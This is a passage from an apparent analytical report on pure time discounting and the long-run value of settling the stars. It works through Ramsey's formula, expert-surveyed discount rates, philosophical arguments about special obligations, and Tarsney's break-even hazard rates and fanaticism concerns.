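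Discounting by experienced time makes more sense for one long-lived mind than for a civilization. Someone who first exists a thousand years from now has not experienced any wait, so the rule gives no discount rate for that person's welfare unless the wait is measured by someone else's experience. The discount would then depend on whether that other mind runs fast, runs slowly or is asleep. Discounting by calendar time avoids this problem, but it requires a reason why calendar time matters morally.

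### Physical limits on value

PhilGoetz's possible exception, that knowledge might increase the value of each star exponentially forever, conflicts with physical limits. Sandberg and Manheim (2021) argue in *What Is the Upper Limit of Value?* that beings who value things are physical and can distinguish only finitely many states of the world, so the best state is only finitely better than the worst, however they rank them.

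Sandberg and Manheim calculate that the volume of the Milky Way could store at most 10^134 bits, which allows 2^(10^134) states. If value could grow as large as that number, 2 percent growth could continue for more than 10^135 years, so this limit is far too high to matter to someone who discounts the future. Sandberg and Manheim doubt, however, that any sensible idea of value consists of storing enormous numbers.

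Their economic estimates are more restrictive. They imagine turning the mass of the galaxy into 4 × 10^40 people, each producing a million dollars of value a year for 100,000 years. Compared with $50 quadrillion, their figure for the present value of all human production, this amounts to growth of only 0.08 percent a year. Even if each person produced 10^100 dollars a year, the growth rate would be 0.3 percent.

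Over a few thousand years, though, efficiency improvements could matter. If welfare depends on computation, the gap between Bradbury's 10^42 operations and the limit of 10^49 leaves room for a 10-million-fold improvement per star. At 0.5 percent a year, that improvement would take about 3,200 years. In the meantime, it would act like cutting the discount rate from 1 percent to 0.5 percent, which multiplies the frontier's total by sixteen. At 3 percent a year, the improvement would take about 540 years.

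A finite limit has also led to the suggestion that the universe is too small to care about. In *Beyond Astronomical Waste*, Wei Dai recalls an earlier argument for this. Someone who cares about total welfare but doesn't yet know how much their universe can hold should be willing to give up influence in a universe with modest resources for more influence in one with vastly greater resources. Our universe seems to have modest resources, so perhaps that person should now act as if they had made the trade and leave its resources to people with other aims.

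Wei Dai accepts that many total utilitarians will reject this, and nobody made the trade. Discounting weakens the argument further, because if most of the additional resources in a larger universe would become available only after millions of years, a person with a 1 percent discount rate would have had almost no reason to give up anything here for them.

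## Which discount rate belongs in the calculation

The totals so far use discount rates from 0.1 to 6.9 percent a year, but this report has mostly not examined whether there is good reason to adopt them. The rates that governments and investors publish do not settle the question, because they almost always apply to goods and not to welfare. A formula usually credited to Frank Ramsey, a Cambridge mathematician and philosopher of the 1920s, relates the discount rate on goods to the rate on welfare.

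### Ramsey's formula

The consumption discount rate is

r = δ + ηg.

Here δ is the pure time discount rate and g is the growth rate of consumption per person. If someone's consumption rises by 1 percent, the welfare they would get from one more unit of goods falls by η percent.

Gluzberg and Katz (2018), in *Planetary boundaries of consumption growth*, derive the formula by imagining a society that gives up a little consumption now for a sure payment t years later. The fair price is the one that leaves total discounted welfare unchanged. If an extra unit of goods brings welfare in proportion to c^(−η) to a person who consumes c, one unit of goods at time t is worth

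e^(−δt) × (c_t/c_0)^(−η)

units today. When consumption grows at a constant rate g, the ratio c_t/c_0 is e^(gt), and the whole expression becomes e^(−(δ+ηg)t).

Suppose δ is 1 percent, η is 1.5 and consumption grows by 2 percent a year. Then r is 1 + 1.5 × 2 = 4 percent. After 100 years people consume 7.4 times as much, so an extra dollar brings them only 5 percent of the welfare it would bring today. Welfare itself is discounted at only 1 percent a year, so a unit of welfare in 100 years counts for 37 percent as much as one today. Together, these two factors make a dollar in 100 years worth about 2 cents now.

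Mistakenly using 4 percent instead of 1 percent in the frontier formula would divide the total by 4⁴, or 256. If the launch were 100 years away, the mistake would divide it by another 20. It would also misapply Gluzberg and Katz's derivation, which covers only investments that are small compared with the whole economy, because settling the stars would change consumption itself. The safer method is to work out how much welfare the resources produce, including any diminishing returns, and then discount that welfare at δ. Applying r instead would count the diminishing returns twice.

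### What market returns measure

When a commenter challenged his market-based rate of 6.9 percent, PhilGoetz defended it as the rate "computed by the collective intelligence of all the investors on Earth."

Another commenter, Steve Rayhawk, replied that two kinds of investor would make the same trades. One discounts later welfare at exactly the market rate. The other cares only about something that money can buy in the distant future, and prefers a dollar now because it will have grown by then. Market behavior therefore cannot show which kind of investor is trading. Rayhawk thought neither description was quite plausible, but the second was closer to the truth. Tim Tyler similarly doubted that interest rates reflect human time discounting at all, since money is only a means to other things.

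In Binder's model of saving, an economy grows at (λ − δ)/η, which is Ramsey's formula rearranged, with the return on capital λ in place of r. If automated factories can double every year, the return is 69 percent whether people discount welfare (δ) at 1 percent or 5 percent, and only the amount they save differs.

Historical interest rates are also far from 6.9 percent. *Uncertain growth and the value of the future* (Masoliver, Montero and colleagues, 2018) uses interest and inflation records from fourteen countries, covering between 87 and 318 years each. After inflation, the rates were negative about a quarter of the time. They averaged 2.7 percent in the nine countries with the most stable records. Subtracting the 3 points that growth contributes in the example above would leave δ slightly below zero. This would imply that savers in those countries cared more about later welfare than about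 their own, which few people would accept.

The returns cannot last indefinitely. Paul Christiano pointed out in the same discussion that the usual case for exponential discounting starts from an exponential interest rate, which cannot physically continue forever. PhilGoetz's own post depends on that limit. If energy use grew at 6.9 percent a year, industry would need all of the Sun's output within about 440 years. The resources within an expanding frontier grow more slowly than 6.9 percent a year from the forty-fourth year after launch. The commenter roystgnr asked why the growth rate should change so drastically while a discount rate copied from it stayed fixed. Rayhawk answered that discounting for the sake of investment opportunities lasts only as long as the opportunities do.

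Market behavior might still be relevant in a narrower way. Beard and Kaczmarek, in *Existential Risk, Astronomical Waste, and the Reasonableness of a Pure Time Preference*, explain that Ramsey included δ partly because social choices must take account of people's actual preferences. On that view, economists should estimate δ by removing growth and the reward for bearing risk from observed returns. But that estimate would describe how savers treat their own next few decades, which is weak evidence about what anyone owes to strangers in the year 3000.

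### When consumption grows as the cube of time

If a fixed population shares the resources of an expanding frontier, consumption per person grows as t³ and its growth rate is 3/t. Ramsey's formula becomes

r = δ + 3η/t.

With δ at 1 percent and η at 1.5, the growth part is 4.5 percent in year 100, 0.45 percent in year 1,000 and 0.045 percent in year 10,000. It falls below δ after 450 years. Between two dates t₁ and t₂, the weight on goods shrinks by

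e^(−δ(t₂−t₁)) × (t₂/t₁)^(−3η).

Only the first factor is exponential. The second reduces the weight about 32,000-fold between years 100 and 1,000, whereas a constant 4.5 percent rate would reduce it by a factor of 4 × 10^17. Someone who assumes cubic growth but still discounts using today's growth rate therefore undervalues distant goods by a factor of trillions.

If the population grows in step with resources, consumption per person stays constant, so the growth part is zero and r equals δ from the start. In this case, welfare is proportional to the number of stars.

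Gluzberg and Katz reach a similar result for a civilization that stays on Earth. They assume that consumption follows an S-shaped curve towards a ceiling set by the planet's resources. The average discount rate over long periods then falls towards δ, and they estimate that this effect could become the main reason for declining rates in about a century at the earliest. If consumption leveled off at 100 times today's level and η were 1.5, growth would reduce the weight on goods by a factor of 1,000 and no more. In both cases, δ alone determines whether the very distant future counts.

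### Rates that people defend

Ramsey called discounting later welfare "ethically indefensible" and attributed it to weakness of imagination. The philosopher Derek Parfit later rejected six arguments for the practice, including the argument from risk. He accepted that uncertain benefits count for less, but held that the uncertainty should be included in the estimate of each outcome, not in a discount for time. Almost all philosophers who write on the subject agree that the right rate is zero, according to *Time discounting, consistency and special obligations* (Lloyd 2021).

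Ramsey was less consistent than his famous phrase suggests. Beard and Kaczmarek quote another piece in which he applied perspective to time as well as space and wrote of the cooling of the world that "its present value at compound discount is almost nothing."

The economist Nicholas Stern used a discount rate of 0.1 percent a year in a 2006 report on climate change for the British government. This is a hazard rate, because Stern discounted only for the chance that humanity goes extinct for reasons unconnected with the choice at hand. Beard and Kaczmarek note that even this rate would make a person more likely to die in a human extinction than in a car crash. The rate also need not stay constant. If the risk fell to zero once people had settled many stars, the discount factor would stop falling and would no longer outweigh cubic growth.

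Masoliver and colleagues report a rate of 1.4 percent for Stern and 4 percent, sometimes 6, for his critic William Nordhaus. These are rates on goods, so they include a part for growth as well as δ. The growth part is 1.3 points in Stern's figure. If it were the same in Nordhaus's 4 percent, his δ would be 2.7 percent. But Nordhaus also favored a high η, which makes the growth part larger. Doubling it would lower his δ to 1.4 percent, close to the 1.5 percent used in his climate model.

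A high η also has awkward consequences. Stern and Chris Taylor objected that an η of 3 implies that a dollar does 5³, or 125, times as much good for someone with a fifth of a rich person's resources. Taking money from the rich to give to the poor would then be worthwhile even if more than 99 percent of it were lost in the transfer.

*Discounting Disentangled* (Drupp, Freeman and colleagues, 2018) surveyed over 200 experts. More than three-quarters of them could accept a discount rate of 2 percent on goods, although most did not use Ramsey's simple formula to reach their recommendations. They agreed less about δ. The most common answer was zero, the median was 0.5 percent and the mean was 1.1 percent, according to the survey results quoted in Marginal Revolution's *How much do the experts wish to discount the future by?* (2018).

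The public's answers depend on the wording. In a 2003 study by Shane Frederick, which Lloyd discusses, the median respondent thought saving 324 lives in 100 years was as good as saving 100 lives this year. That implies a discount rate of ln(3.24)/100, or about 1.2 percent a year. But 64 percent of respondents said that a death from pollution in 100 years would be just as bad as one next year. Lloyd's explanation is that people can think two deaths equally bad and still feel a stronger duty to prevent the nearer one.

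The next table applies the frontier formulas at these rates, assuming 0.004 stars per cubic light-year and counting time from the launch. The third and fourth columns compare the frontier's value with that of the Sun alone.

| δ | Source of the rate | Light speed | A tenth of light speed | Fraction of value after year 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Ramsey, Parfit | No finite total | No finite total | Nearly all |
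| 0.1% | Stern | 100 million | 100,000 | 0.98 |
| 0.5% | Median expert | 800,000 | 800 | 0.27 |
| 1.1% | Mean of experts | 76,000 | 76 | 0.005 |
| 1.5% | Nordhaus | 30,000 | 30 | 0.0002 |
| 6.9% | PhilGoetz, from market returns | 300 | 0.3 | 5 × 10^−26 |

(The thinning of the galaxy's disc would more than halve the 100 million.) If welfare is proportional to resources, a frontier is worth far more than the Sun at the rates defended for welfare, even with slow ships. Only the market rate reverses that. The share of value that lies beyond year 1,000 is much less settled. It falls from 98 percent at Stern's rate to half a percent at the experts' mean, so people whose rates differ by one percentage point can disagree completely about whether most of the value lies in the far future.

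### Can a positive rate on welfare be reasonable?

The standard objection to a positive rate, which Lloyd quotes from the philosopher Simon Caney, is that a person's date of birth is as arbitrary a reason for caring less about them as their race or gender. Its defenders mostly accept that later welfare is worth just as much in itself, but argue that people alive now have a special relationship with people in the nearer future, as parents do with their own children.

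They also have a reason to be dissatisfied with a discount rate of zero. Beard and Kaczmarek cite a case from the economist Kenneth Arrow, in which only the first generation can invest, and every unit it gives up yields a small benefit in every later period forever. Without discounting, the endless benefits outweigh any finite loss, so the first generation should keep giving up more until it has almost nothing left. Arrow found this burden unacceptable. But the case shows only that morality should not demand unlimited sacrifice, and a direct limit on what each generation owes would prevent that without discounting.

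Andreas Mogensen argues from parents' partiality toward their children. Most future people are strangers to any given person alive now, but the next generation as a whole is the present generation's children, and later generations are more distant relatives. Mogensen concludes that the world community is permitted to care more about the generations nearest to it. He concedes that the ultimate consideration is distance in the family tree, which distance in time only roughly tracks.

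This argument can produce an exponential discount. A child inherits half of a parent's genes and a grandchild a quarter, so if concern followed that fraction, it would halve with every generation. Generations of 30 years would give a rate of 2.3 percent a year, and generations of 100 years only 0.7 percent. But Mogensen's argument concerns the whole community, and even a distant descendant inherits all their genes from people alive today, apart from mutations. By that measure, the community's kinship with its descendants never declines. Genes may be the wrong measure of what matters about family, but then the argument needs some other reason for concern to fall by the same proportion each year. It also gives no obvious rate for simulated minds without parents.

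**Shared moral concern.** Lloyd asks which of two missiles someone trapped in a bunker should stop if they can stop only one. One will kill 5,000 people in five days, and the other will kill 6,000 people in seventy years. Many of the people Lloyd asked would stop the first. If they discount exponentially, their rate must be above about 0.26 percent a year.

To justify this choice, Lloyd defines a person's region of moral concern as everything the laws of physics allow them to influence from where and when they are. This region spreads into the future no faster than light. The person in the bunker shares more of it with people living next week than with people living in seventy years, because some of the events in between will be over by the time the later people could act. Lloyd suggests that this shared burden creates a special obligation, as friendship does. The overlap depends on when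 people live but not where, so the argument supports no extra discount for living far from Earth.

Beard and Kaczmarek doubt that shared burdens work this way. They imagine George, who can rescue either his daughter or his ex-wife from a fire. His ex-wife is now a stranger to him, but she shares his duty to care for their children. If shared duties strengthened the duty to rescue, George might have to save her instead of his daughter, which they think absurd. Lloyd avoids that result by counting only what people could possibly influence, and Beard and Kaczmarek ask why mere possibility should matter.

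Even if the argument succeeds, it does not support exponential discounting, which Lloyd explicitly rejects. At a constant 1 percent a year, one life now outweighs a billion lives about 2,070 years from now, and Lloyd thinks no delay could justify that preference. Special obligations add to a general duty to help anyone, so the weight on distant people should fall only to some positive minimum. Lloyd finds it plausible that this minimum is below 1/500. A weight that fell by 1 percent a year would reach 1/500 after about 620 years. If it then stayed constant, the value of a cubic frontier would grow without limit, as it does with no discounting. A minimum of 1/500 can change a comparison between one life now and a few hundred later, which is how Lloyd uses it, but it makes little difference to Bostrom's figure of 10^29 lives for each second of delay.

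Beard and Kaczmarek argue that the present generation should favor its own members because people can help those who live later but not those who lived earlier. They draw an analogy with miners trapped in two shafts, joined by a tunnel that rescuers can use only from the first to the second. Miners in the second shaft can receive help from rescuers in both, while those in the first can receive it only from their own. If every rescuer treated all the miners alike, those in the second shaft would receive more care, so rescuers in the first should favor the miners beside them.

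Beard and Kaczmarek's second point concerns access to spacetime, which they treat as a resource. Earlier people can influence more of the future, so their investments have longer to grow, and it will often be cheapest for them to pay for things that benefit everyone. Beard and Kaczmarek think it is unfair to make earlier people bear the costs for that reason alone. Later people can draw on the results of a longer past and will probably be better off.

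These considerations favor the present but don't determine by how much. On one simple reading, concern for a person should be inversely proportional to the number of people who could help them. For a constant population, that number grows in proportion to time. For a frontier whose population grows as t³, it grows roughly as t⁴. In both cases, the population multiplied by its weight falls as 1/t, so the years from 1,000 to 10,000 count as much as those from 100 to 1,000, and each later tenfold span counts the same. The present gets some priority, but the total over all future years doesn't converge.

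Beard and Kaczmarek suggest one exponential test. They would ask present people to bear a cost for the future only if the benefit exceeds it by more than the long-term interest rate. At 5 percent, a benefit 1,000 years away would have to be 5 × 10^21 times the cost. As with market returns, the problem is that no economy can offer 5 percent for that long. They also admit that they don't yet have an answer for a case where future people could help one another but we know they won't.

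Extinction is a hard case for Beard and Kaczmarek's argument because it leaves no later people to share the work. They accept that discounting weakens the case for preventing extinction, but call the effect "relatively small and unimportant" without giving a discount rate. For a frontier expanding at light speed, raising δ from 0.1 to 1 percent divides the discounted total by up to 10,000. This is a substantial reduction, although what remains could still be very large.

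They also discuss the view that only people who already exist matter, and suggest that the discount should then follow ordinary mortality, which was about 0.8 percent a year in 2021. A constant 0.8 percent would leave 45 percent of the weight after 100 years, but by then nearly everyone now alive will be dead unless medicine greatly extends their lives. The weights on this view would therefore fall much faster than a constant rate implies, and a frontier launched in a century would count for almost nothing.

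### Why the usual discount is exponential

None of these arguments leads naturally to a constant yearly rate, and the usual reason for choosing one has little to do with ethics. The economist Paul Samuelson proposed a constant rate in 1937 for simplicity, and *An AGI with Time-Inconsistent Preferences* (2019) quotes his warning about the "arbitrariness of these assumptions."

Exponential discounting keeps an agent's plans consistent over time. If an agent weights benefits only by how far away they are, it will keep to its plans only if the relative weight of any two dates stays the same as both come nearer. Each extra year of delay must therefore reduce the weight by the same proportion, and only an exponential does that. *Time Consistent Discounting* (2011) credits the proof to the economist Robert Strotz and warns that agents with other weights can behave extremely badly.

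Hyperbolic discounting is the best-known alternative. It gives a benefit t years away a weight of 1/(1 + kt), which falls quickly at first and then more and more slowly. If k is 0.01, one unit of welfare in year 100 is worth 0.50 today and 1.6 units in year 200 are worth 0.53, so the agent plans to wait for the larger benefit. When year 100 arrives, they are worth 1 and 0.8, and the agent takes the smaller benefit instead. *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* (2024) notes that people in experiments change their minds in this way.

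Such behavior may reflect circumstances more than impatience. *Microfoundations of Discounting* (2019) models a person who chooses the payment that makes their wealth grow fastest. If the person's other wealth grows by a fixed amount each year, they can discount hyperbolically without any psychological preference for the present.

The proof covers only agents who always measure delay from the present, as Rayhawk and Christiano objected, so it does not justify PhilGoetz's dismissal of every form except the exponential as irrational. An agent could instead give each calendar year a permanent weight, such as one divided by the fifth power of the number of years since 2000. Its plans would never change, because the relative weight of any two years would stay the same. However, somebody would have to justify giving the year 2000 special importance. Consistency also does not determine the rate,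 since not discounting at all is exponential discounting with δ equal to zero.

Lloyd accepts that a minimum weight leads to inconsistency over time, and argues that ordinary obligations can have the same structure. A man might found a museum for his first wife's archaeological discoveries, knowing that he will later marry a cancer researcher and owe more to her work. He has a reason now to write a charter that he cannot change later. Carl Shulman thought that most people have similarly inconsistent preferences about future generations. They favor the living, but care hardly more about people 100 generations away than about people 101 generations away, and would bind their successors to a more patient policy if they could.

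### Hyperbolic weights and cubic growth

If welfare grows as the cube of time, a discount weight that falls as a power of time must fall faster than 1/t⁴ to keep total value finite. The fifth-power schedule does. Hyperbolic weights fall only as 1/t, so the discounted value of each year's welfare keeps rising, roughly as t². With k at 0.01, this value is about 180 times as high in year 1,000 as in year 100, and it rises another 109-fold by year 10,000.

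In the discussion of PhilGoetz's post, Paul Crowley passed on a suggestion that people should use hyperbolic weights because those are the weights they actually have, and noted that the far future would then still matter. He was right, and such weights would hardly reduce its importance. If stars were evenly spread and the frontier kept expanding for a million years, all but about a billionth of the discounted value would come after year 1,000.

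Even if a civilization never grew beyond using the Sun, its total discounted value would be infinite, because the sum of 1/(1 + kt) over all future years is infinite. If the civilization lasted a million years, about 74 percent of its discounted value would come after the first thousand.

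## Break-even rates, and what uncertainty does to them

A break-even rate is the discount rate at which two options have equal present value. Someone choosing between a benefit now and a better chance of settling the stars should choose the stars if their discount rate is below the break-even rate, and the benefit now if it is above. Tarsney has published the fullest comparison of this kind, which weighs cubic growth against a constant hazard rate.

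### A million dollars for health or for survival

Tarsney imagines a foundation with $1 million to give away. It could buy the vitamin A supplements that set his unit of value. At about $3,000 per life saved, they would give 333 people another 30 years each, or 10,000 years in all. The foundation could instead fund research that lowers the risk of human extinction.

To estimate what the research would achieve, he supposes that all of humanity, working on nothing else for a thousand years, could raise its chance of surviving those years by at least one percentage point. Five billion workers would put in 10^16 hours. A million dollars hires about ten people for a year, or 20,000 hours, which is two trillionths of the total. Its proportional share of the one-point gain is therefore a 2 × 10^−14 increase in the probability of survival. He thinks this estimate is almost certainly far too low,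 and chose it to test the case for the far future on unfavorable assumptions.

Even if the research works, its benefit might not last. Humanity could survive the first thousand years and then die out in a war or an epidemic. Or it could die out early and another intelligent species could take its place, so that the accessible universe contains a civilization after all. Either event would cancel the difference that the research made. Tarsney calls these "exogenous nullifying events" and assumes that they occur at a constant rate r. The chance that none has happened after t years is e^(−rt). The expected value of the research is then

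p × ∫ (E + sN(t)) e^(−rt) dt,

where p is 2 × 10^−14, E is the yearly value of life on Earth, s is the yearly value of life around one star, and N(t) is the number of stars settled by time t. The clock starts 1,000 years from now, when settlement also begins. The frontier moves at a tenth of light speed, first through the Milky Way at its average density and then through the far emptier supercluster.

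The break-even rate of about 0.000135 a year, or one nullifying event every 7,400 years, applies to the scenario in which 300 million biological people live around each star. The frontier formula gives the same rate. At his density and speed, 8πnv³ is 5.5 × 10^−7. Multiplying this by 30,000 units of value per star and by p gives 3.3 × 10^−16, and dividing by r⁴ gives one unit when r is 0.000135. At that rate, life on Earth adds less than a ten-thousandth of a unit.

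Simulated minds would multiply the value of each star by about 3 × 10^15. If humanity never leaves Earth, the integral reduces to pE/r, and the threshold falls to 0.000000012 a year. Tarsney calls that extremely demanding, since the yearly chance that a new intelligent species evolves on Earth might alone exceed it. The next table gives the value of the research in units of 10,000 healthy life-years. The first two columns of values are his, and the third scales up the contribution of the stars.

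| Hazard rate per year | Earth only | 300 million people per star | Simulated minds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.0000012 | 0.0000012 | 1 × 10^8 |
| 0.1% | 0.000012 | 0.00034 | 1 × 10^12 |
| 0.01% | 0.00012 | 3.3 | 1 × 10^16 |
| 0.001% | 0.0012 | 33,200 | 1 × 10^20 |
| 0.0001% | 0.012 | 47 million | 2 × 10^23 |

With simulated minds, the research is the better option in every row. The formula gives a break-even hazard above 100 percent a year, but the smooth model stops being accurate at much lower rates, because ships at a tenth of light speed would need over 40 years to reach even the nearest star. Counting only the three stars of Alpha Centauri gives a break-even hazard of about 38 percent a year.

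The Earth-only result depends heavily on the pessimistic value of p. If a million dollars bought a one-in-ten-billion improvement in the odds, and Earth supported a hundred times as much value as it does now, the threshold would rise to 0.6 percent a year. Tarsney considers that level of safety entirely realistic for a civilization on one planet. He also regards his main threshold, 0.000135 (0.0135 percent) a year, as near the high end of plausible long-run hazards. But a 20 percent chance of extinction in every century would mean a hazard of 0.22 percent a year, about 17 times that threshold.

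### Starting the clock today

A pure time discount does not wait a thousand years to begin. To convert the model, replace r with δ and multiply by e^(−δD), where D is the number of years until settlement starts. The break-even condition becomes

K e^(−δD)/δ⁴ = 1,

where K combines p, the value per star, and the 8πnv³ of the frontier formula. For biological settlers K is 3.3 × 10^−16. For simulated minds it is about 1.1, if we use the published value of 10^20 units per star.

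| Life around other stars | Clock starts at launch | From today, launch in 1,000 years | From today, launch in 100 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 million people per star | 0.0135% | 0.0131% | 0.0135% |
| Simulated minds | Over 100% | 1.65% | 9.5% |

The conversion hardly affects the biological threshold but greatly changes the simulated one. Waiting an extra 900 years removes only 11 percent of the value at a rate of 0.0135 percent, but divides it by nearly three million at 1.65 percent.

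Taking logarithms of the break-even condition gives

δD = ln K + 4 ln(1/δ).

The stakes affect the break-even rate only through their logarithm, while the delay multiplies the rate directly. If settlement starts in 1,000 years, making every star a million times more valuable raises the break-even rate only from 1.65 to 2.8 percent. Launching 900 years earlier instead raises it to 9.5 percent. For an agent that discounts from today, an estimate of when ships could leave is therefore more useful than a better estimate of how many minds a star can support.

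Other corrections have modest effects. Restoring the factor of ten missing from the value per star and using the stars near the Sun instead of the galactic average together raise the two simulated thresholds to about 2.3 and 14 percent. The calculation also leaves the 10,000 life-years undiscounted. Discounting them over the 30 years each survivor gains would raise the 9.5 percent threshold to about 10.3 percent.

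Of the rates in the previous section, the experts' mean of 1.1 percent is below 1.65 percent, and Nordhaus's 1.5 percent is just below it. PhilGoetz's 6.9 percent is below the break-even rate only if settlement starts early. All three are far above the biological threshold. With p at 2 × 10^−14, someone who discounts welfare at even 0.1 percent should buy the supplements unless they give some credence to much larger populations around each star.

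### Why the lowest rate takes over

All these thresholds assume that the agent knows the discount rate. An agent that is unsure should average the discount factors instead of the rates, as Weitzman (1998) showed in *Why the Far-Distant Future Should Be Discounted at Its Lowest Possible Rate*. If rate δ₁ has probability p₁, rate δ₂ has probability p₂, and so on, a unit of value in year t has an expected weight today of

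A(t) = p₁e^(−δ₁t) + p₂e^(−δ₂t) + …

The effective rate at time t is the proportional rate at which A(t) falls. It equals the average of the candidate rates, each weighted by its term in the sum. Terms with higher rates shrink faster, so the effective rate falls towards the lowest candidate as t increases.

Suppose an agent is 99 percent confident that the right rate is 2 percent and 1 percent confident that it is 0.1 percent.

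| Year | Share of the expected weight due to the 0.1% rate | Effective rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 1.98% |
| 100 | 6% | 1.88% |
| 242 | 50% | 1.05% |
| 500 | 99.3% | 0.11% |
| 1,000 | Nearly 100% | 0.10% |

The effect on a frontier's total is very large because the total varies with the inverse fourth power of the rate. The 2 percent possibility contributes 0.99/0.02⁴, or about 6.2 million, and the 0.1 percent possibility contributes 0.01/0.001⁴, or 10 billion. The expected total is about 1,600 times the 2 percent possibility's contribution, and it equals the total at a known rate of 0.32 percent. Launching 100 years from now would multiply that ratio by nearly seven. For a frontier moving at light speed, the thinning of the galaxy's disc would more than halve the ratio.

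Uncertainty about the rate also shifts most of the value later. At 2 percent, only about three millionths of the value comes more than 1,000 years after launch. In the mixture, 98 percent does, although the agent is 99 percent sure of the higher rate. The lower rate would contribute as much as the higher one at a credence of only one in 160,000.

A discount rate ten times lower can be 10,000 times less probable and still contribute as much to the total expected value. If an agent spreads its credence evenly over every rate from zero to 3 percent, the expected value of an endless cubic frontier is infinite. It is finite only if the credence in rates below δ shrinks faster than δ⁴ as δ approaches zero. A real frontier would run short of new stars at the edge of the galaxy, which weakens the effect at very low rates. Tarsney also ends his calculation when the last stars burn out, after about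 10^14 years.

Weitzman's *Additive Damages, Fat-Tailed Climate Dynamics, and Uncertain Discounting* (2011) finds a similar divergence in the economics of climate change. His model combines an uncertain pure time discount rate with a distribution of possible warming whose spread grows without limit. If the rate has even an infinitesimal probability of being near zero, expected discounted damage tends to infinity.

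Averaging exponential discount factors can also produce discounting that is not exponential. Brody and Hughston (2018), in *Social Discounting and the Long Rate of Interest*, consider a population of exponential discounters whose rates differ. If the rates follow an exponential distribution with mean L, so that low rates are the most common, the average discount factor at time t is 1/(1 + Lt). Under this hyperbolic weight, cubic growth has no finite total. A society of exponential discounters that averaged its members' discount factors could therefore give the far future overwhelming weight.

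### Doubt about a hazard and doubt about ethics

Weitzman originally wrote about the future return on capital, which sets a discount rate on goods. He could not know whether some unimagined technology would make the next century very productive or whether growth would disappoint, and those futures imply different rates. The result holds only if the uncertainty persists. If the rate were drawn at random every year, with a 99 percent chance of 2 percent and a 1 percent chance of 0.1 percent, high and low draws would average out and the effective rate would stay near 1.98 percent forever.

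Whether real interest rates persist in this way is an empirical question. *Discounting the Distant Future* (2000) examined two centuries of American rates and concluded that lasting uncertainty should lower the rate for the distant future. Freeman, Groom and Pizer note that Britain and France have adopted official discount rates that decline with time, and trace the idea to Weitzman.

The case for averaging is stronger when the hazard is uncertain, because it follows from ordinary probability. The discount factor is the chance of surviving to year t. If the hazard is unknown, that chance is the average of the survival chances under each hypothesis. *Hyperbolic Discounting of the Far-Distant Future* (Anchugina, Ryan and Slinko, 2017) gives an unknown constant hazard as one natural case of the theorem.

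Survival is also evidence about the hazard. Suppose the 2 percent and 0.1 percent in the example are yearly risks of extinction. A civilization still alive in year 500 should have raised its credence in the lower risk from 1 percent to 99.3 percent. Tarsney makes the same observation about r, which behaves as if it declined over time even though its true value is constant.

When the uncertainty about δ is moral, an agent who averages the two hypotheses must decide how much a unit of welfare on one is worth on the other. On one hypothesis, welfare in year 500 matters e^(−10) times as much as welfare today, and on the other it matters e^(−0.5) times as much. The calculation above assumes, without argument, that welfare today has the same value on both.

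That assumption is natural, but the agent could instead assume that welfare 1,000 years after launch has the same value on both theories. Welfare at launch would then be about 180 million times more valuable on the 2 percent theory than on the 0.1 percent theory, and the 2 percent theory would contribute roughly 100,000 times as much to the frontier's expected value. This would reverse the ranking without changing either theory or the agent's confidence in them. The agent could also adjust the scales so that the frontier as a whole is equally valuable on both theories, in which case the 2 percent theory would dominate simply because the agent has 99 percent confidence in it.

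People with different discount rates mostly agree about the value of relieving a headache this afternoon, so small everyday choices favor today as the common reference point. Tarsney expects that on any scale that looks sensible for small choices, theories that add up welfare will far outweigh their rivals when the stakes are astronomical. He adds that philosophers disagree about whether anyone should maximize expected value across moral theories. On some alternatives, an agent acts on the theory it finds most credible, which here would mean discounting at 2 percent.

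An agent also learns nothing about ethics by surviving, so in year 500 it would still be 99 percent confident in the 2 percent rate. If it measures delay from its own present, it would discount the next century at nearly 2 percent a year, although its original plan used 0.11 percent. Averaging over moral views can therefore lead an agent to overturn its own long-term plans, as hyperbolic discounters do, a problem that averaging over hazards does not cause.

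Brody and Hughston recommend keeping the two kinds of discount separate. They would count the risk of a calamity as part of the uncertainty in a project's payoff, and reserve the discount function for the weight that a society chooses to give the future. The frontier formula adds the two rates, so with a pure rate δ and a hazard h, the total is proportional to 1/(δ + h)⁴. If δ is 1 percent, reducing the hazard from 0.01 to 0.0001 percent barely changes the total.

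### Reliance on minuscule probabilities

Tarsney applies the same reasoning to all the uncertain quantities in his model. He names the smallest credence he thinks a reasonable person could give to each favorable hypothesis, then calculates the least the research could be worth given those credences. He does this rather than guess a full probability distribution for each quantity because the results would depend on the extreme ends of the distributions, where guesses are least reliable.

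He gives interstellar settlement a one-in-a-thousand chance of ever happening. If it does happen, he gives a one-in-a-thousand chance to a hazard of at most one in a million per year, and a one-in-a-million chance to simulated minds. The remaining probability goes to an Earth-bound future or to his earlier cautious values, with a hazard of 0.1 percent per year.

| Hypotheses with some credence | Joint probability | Least value of the research |
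|---|---|---|
| Settlement | 10^−3 | 0.000012 |
| Settlement and low hazard | 10^−6 | 47 |
| Settlement and simulated minds | 10^−9 | 1,100 |
| All of these | 10^−12 | 160 billion |

Speed matters much less. A one-in-a-hundred chance that ships travel at 80 percent of light speed or more barely changes the first row. But even a one-in-400-billion chance of biological settlement with a hazard of one in 100 million a year would make the research beat the supplements.

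Tarsney is uneasy about an argument that succeeds in this way. If the credences in the last row were exactly right, the million dollars would have about a 2 × 10^−26 chance of producing the outcome that justifies spending it. Philosophers call willingness to act on such odds fanaticism. Tarsney compares it to Pascal's wager, in which a tiny chance of an infinite reward outweighs every ordinary consideration.

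He suggests measuring the problem by listing each option's possible outcomes from worst to best, ignoring a small slice of probability at both ends, and finding how large the slice must be before the choice changes. On cautious assumptions, ignoring outcomes with a combined probability of around 10^−18 might be enough to make the supplements the better choice. On more optimistic assumptions, where $1 million changes the odds of survival by 10^−7 and the other favorable hypotheses are each more likely than not, the slice might have to be 10^−8 or more. That is still small, but people take precautions against personal risks of about that size.

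No accepted rule determines which probabilities an agent may ignore. Tarsney has defended elsewhere a principle that sometimes permits an agent to depart from maximizing expected value when the probabilities are small. He concludes that choices like this one are borderline. One anonymous reviewer of his paper suggested a credence as low as 10^−1000 for simulated minds around every star. Tarsney thinks this is overconfident, but a credence that small would remove such minds from the calculation.

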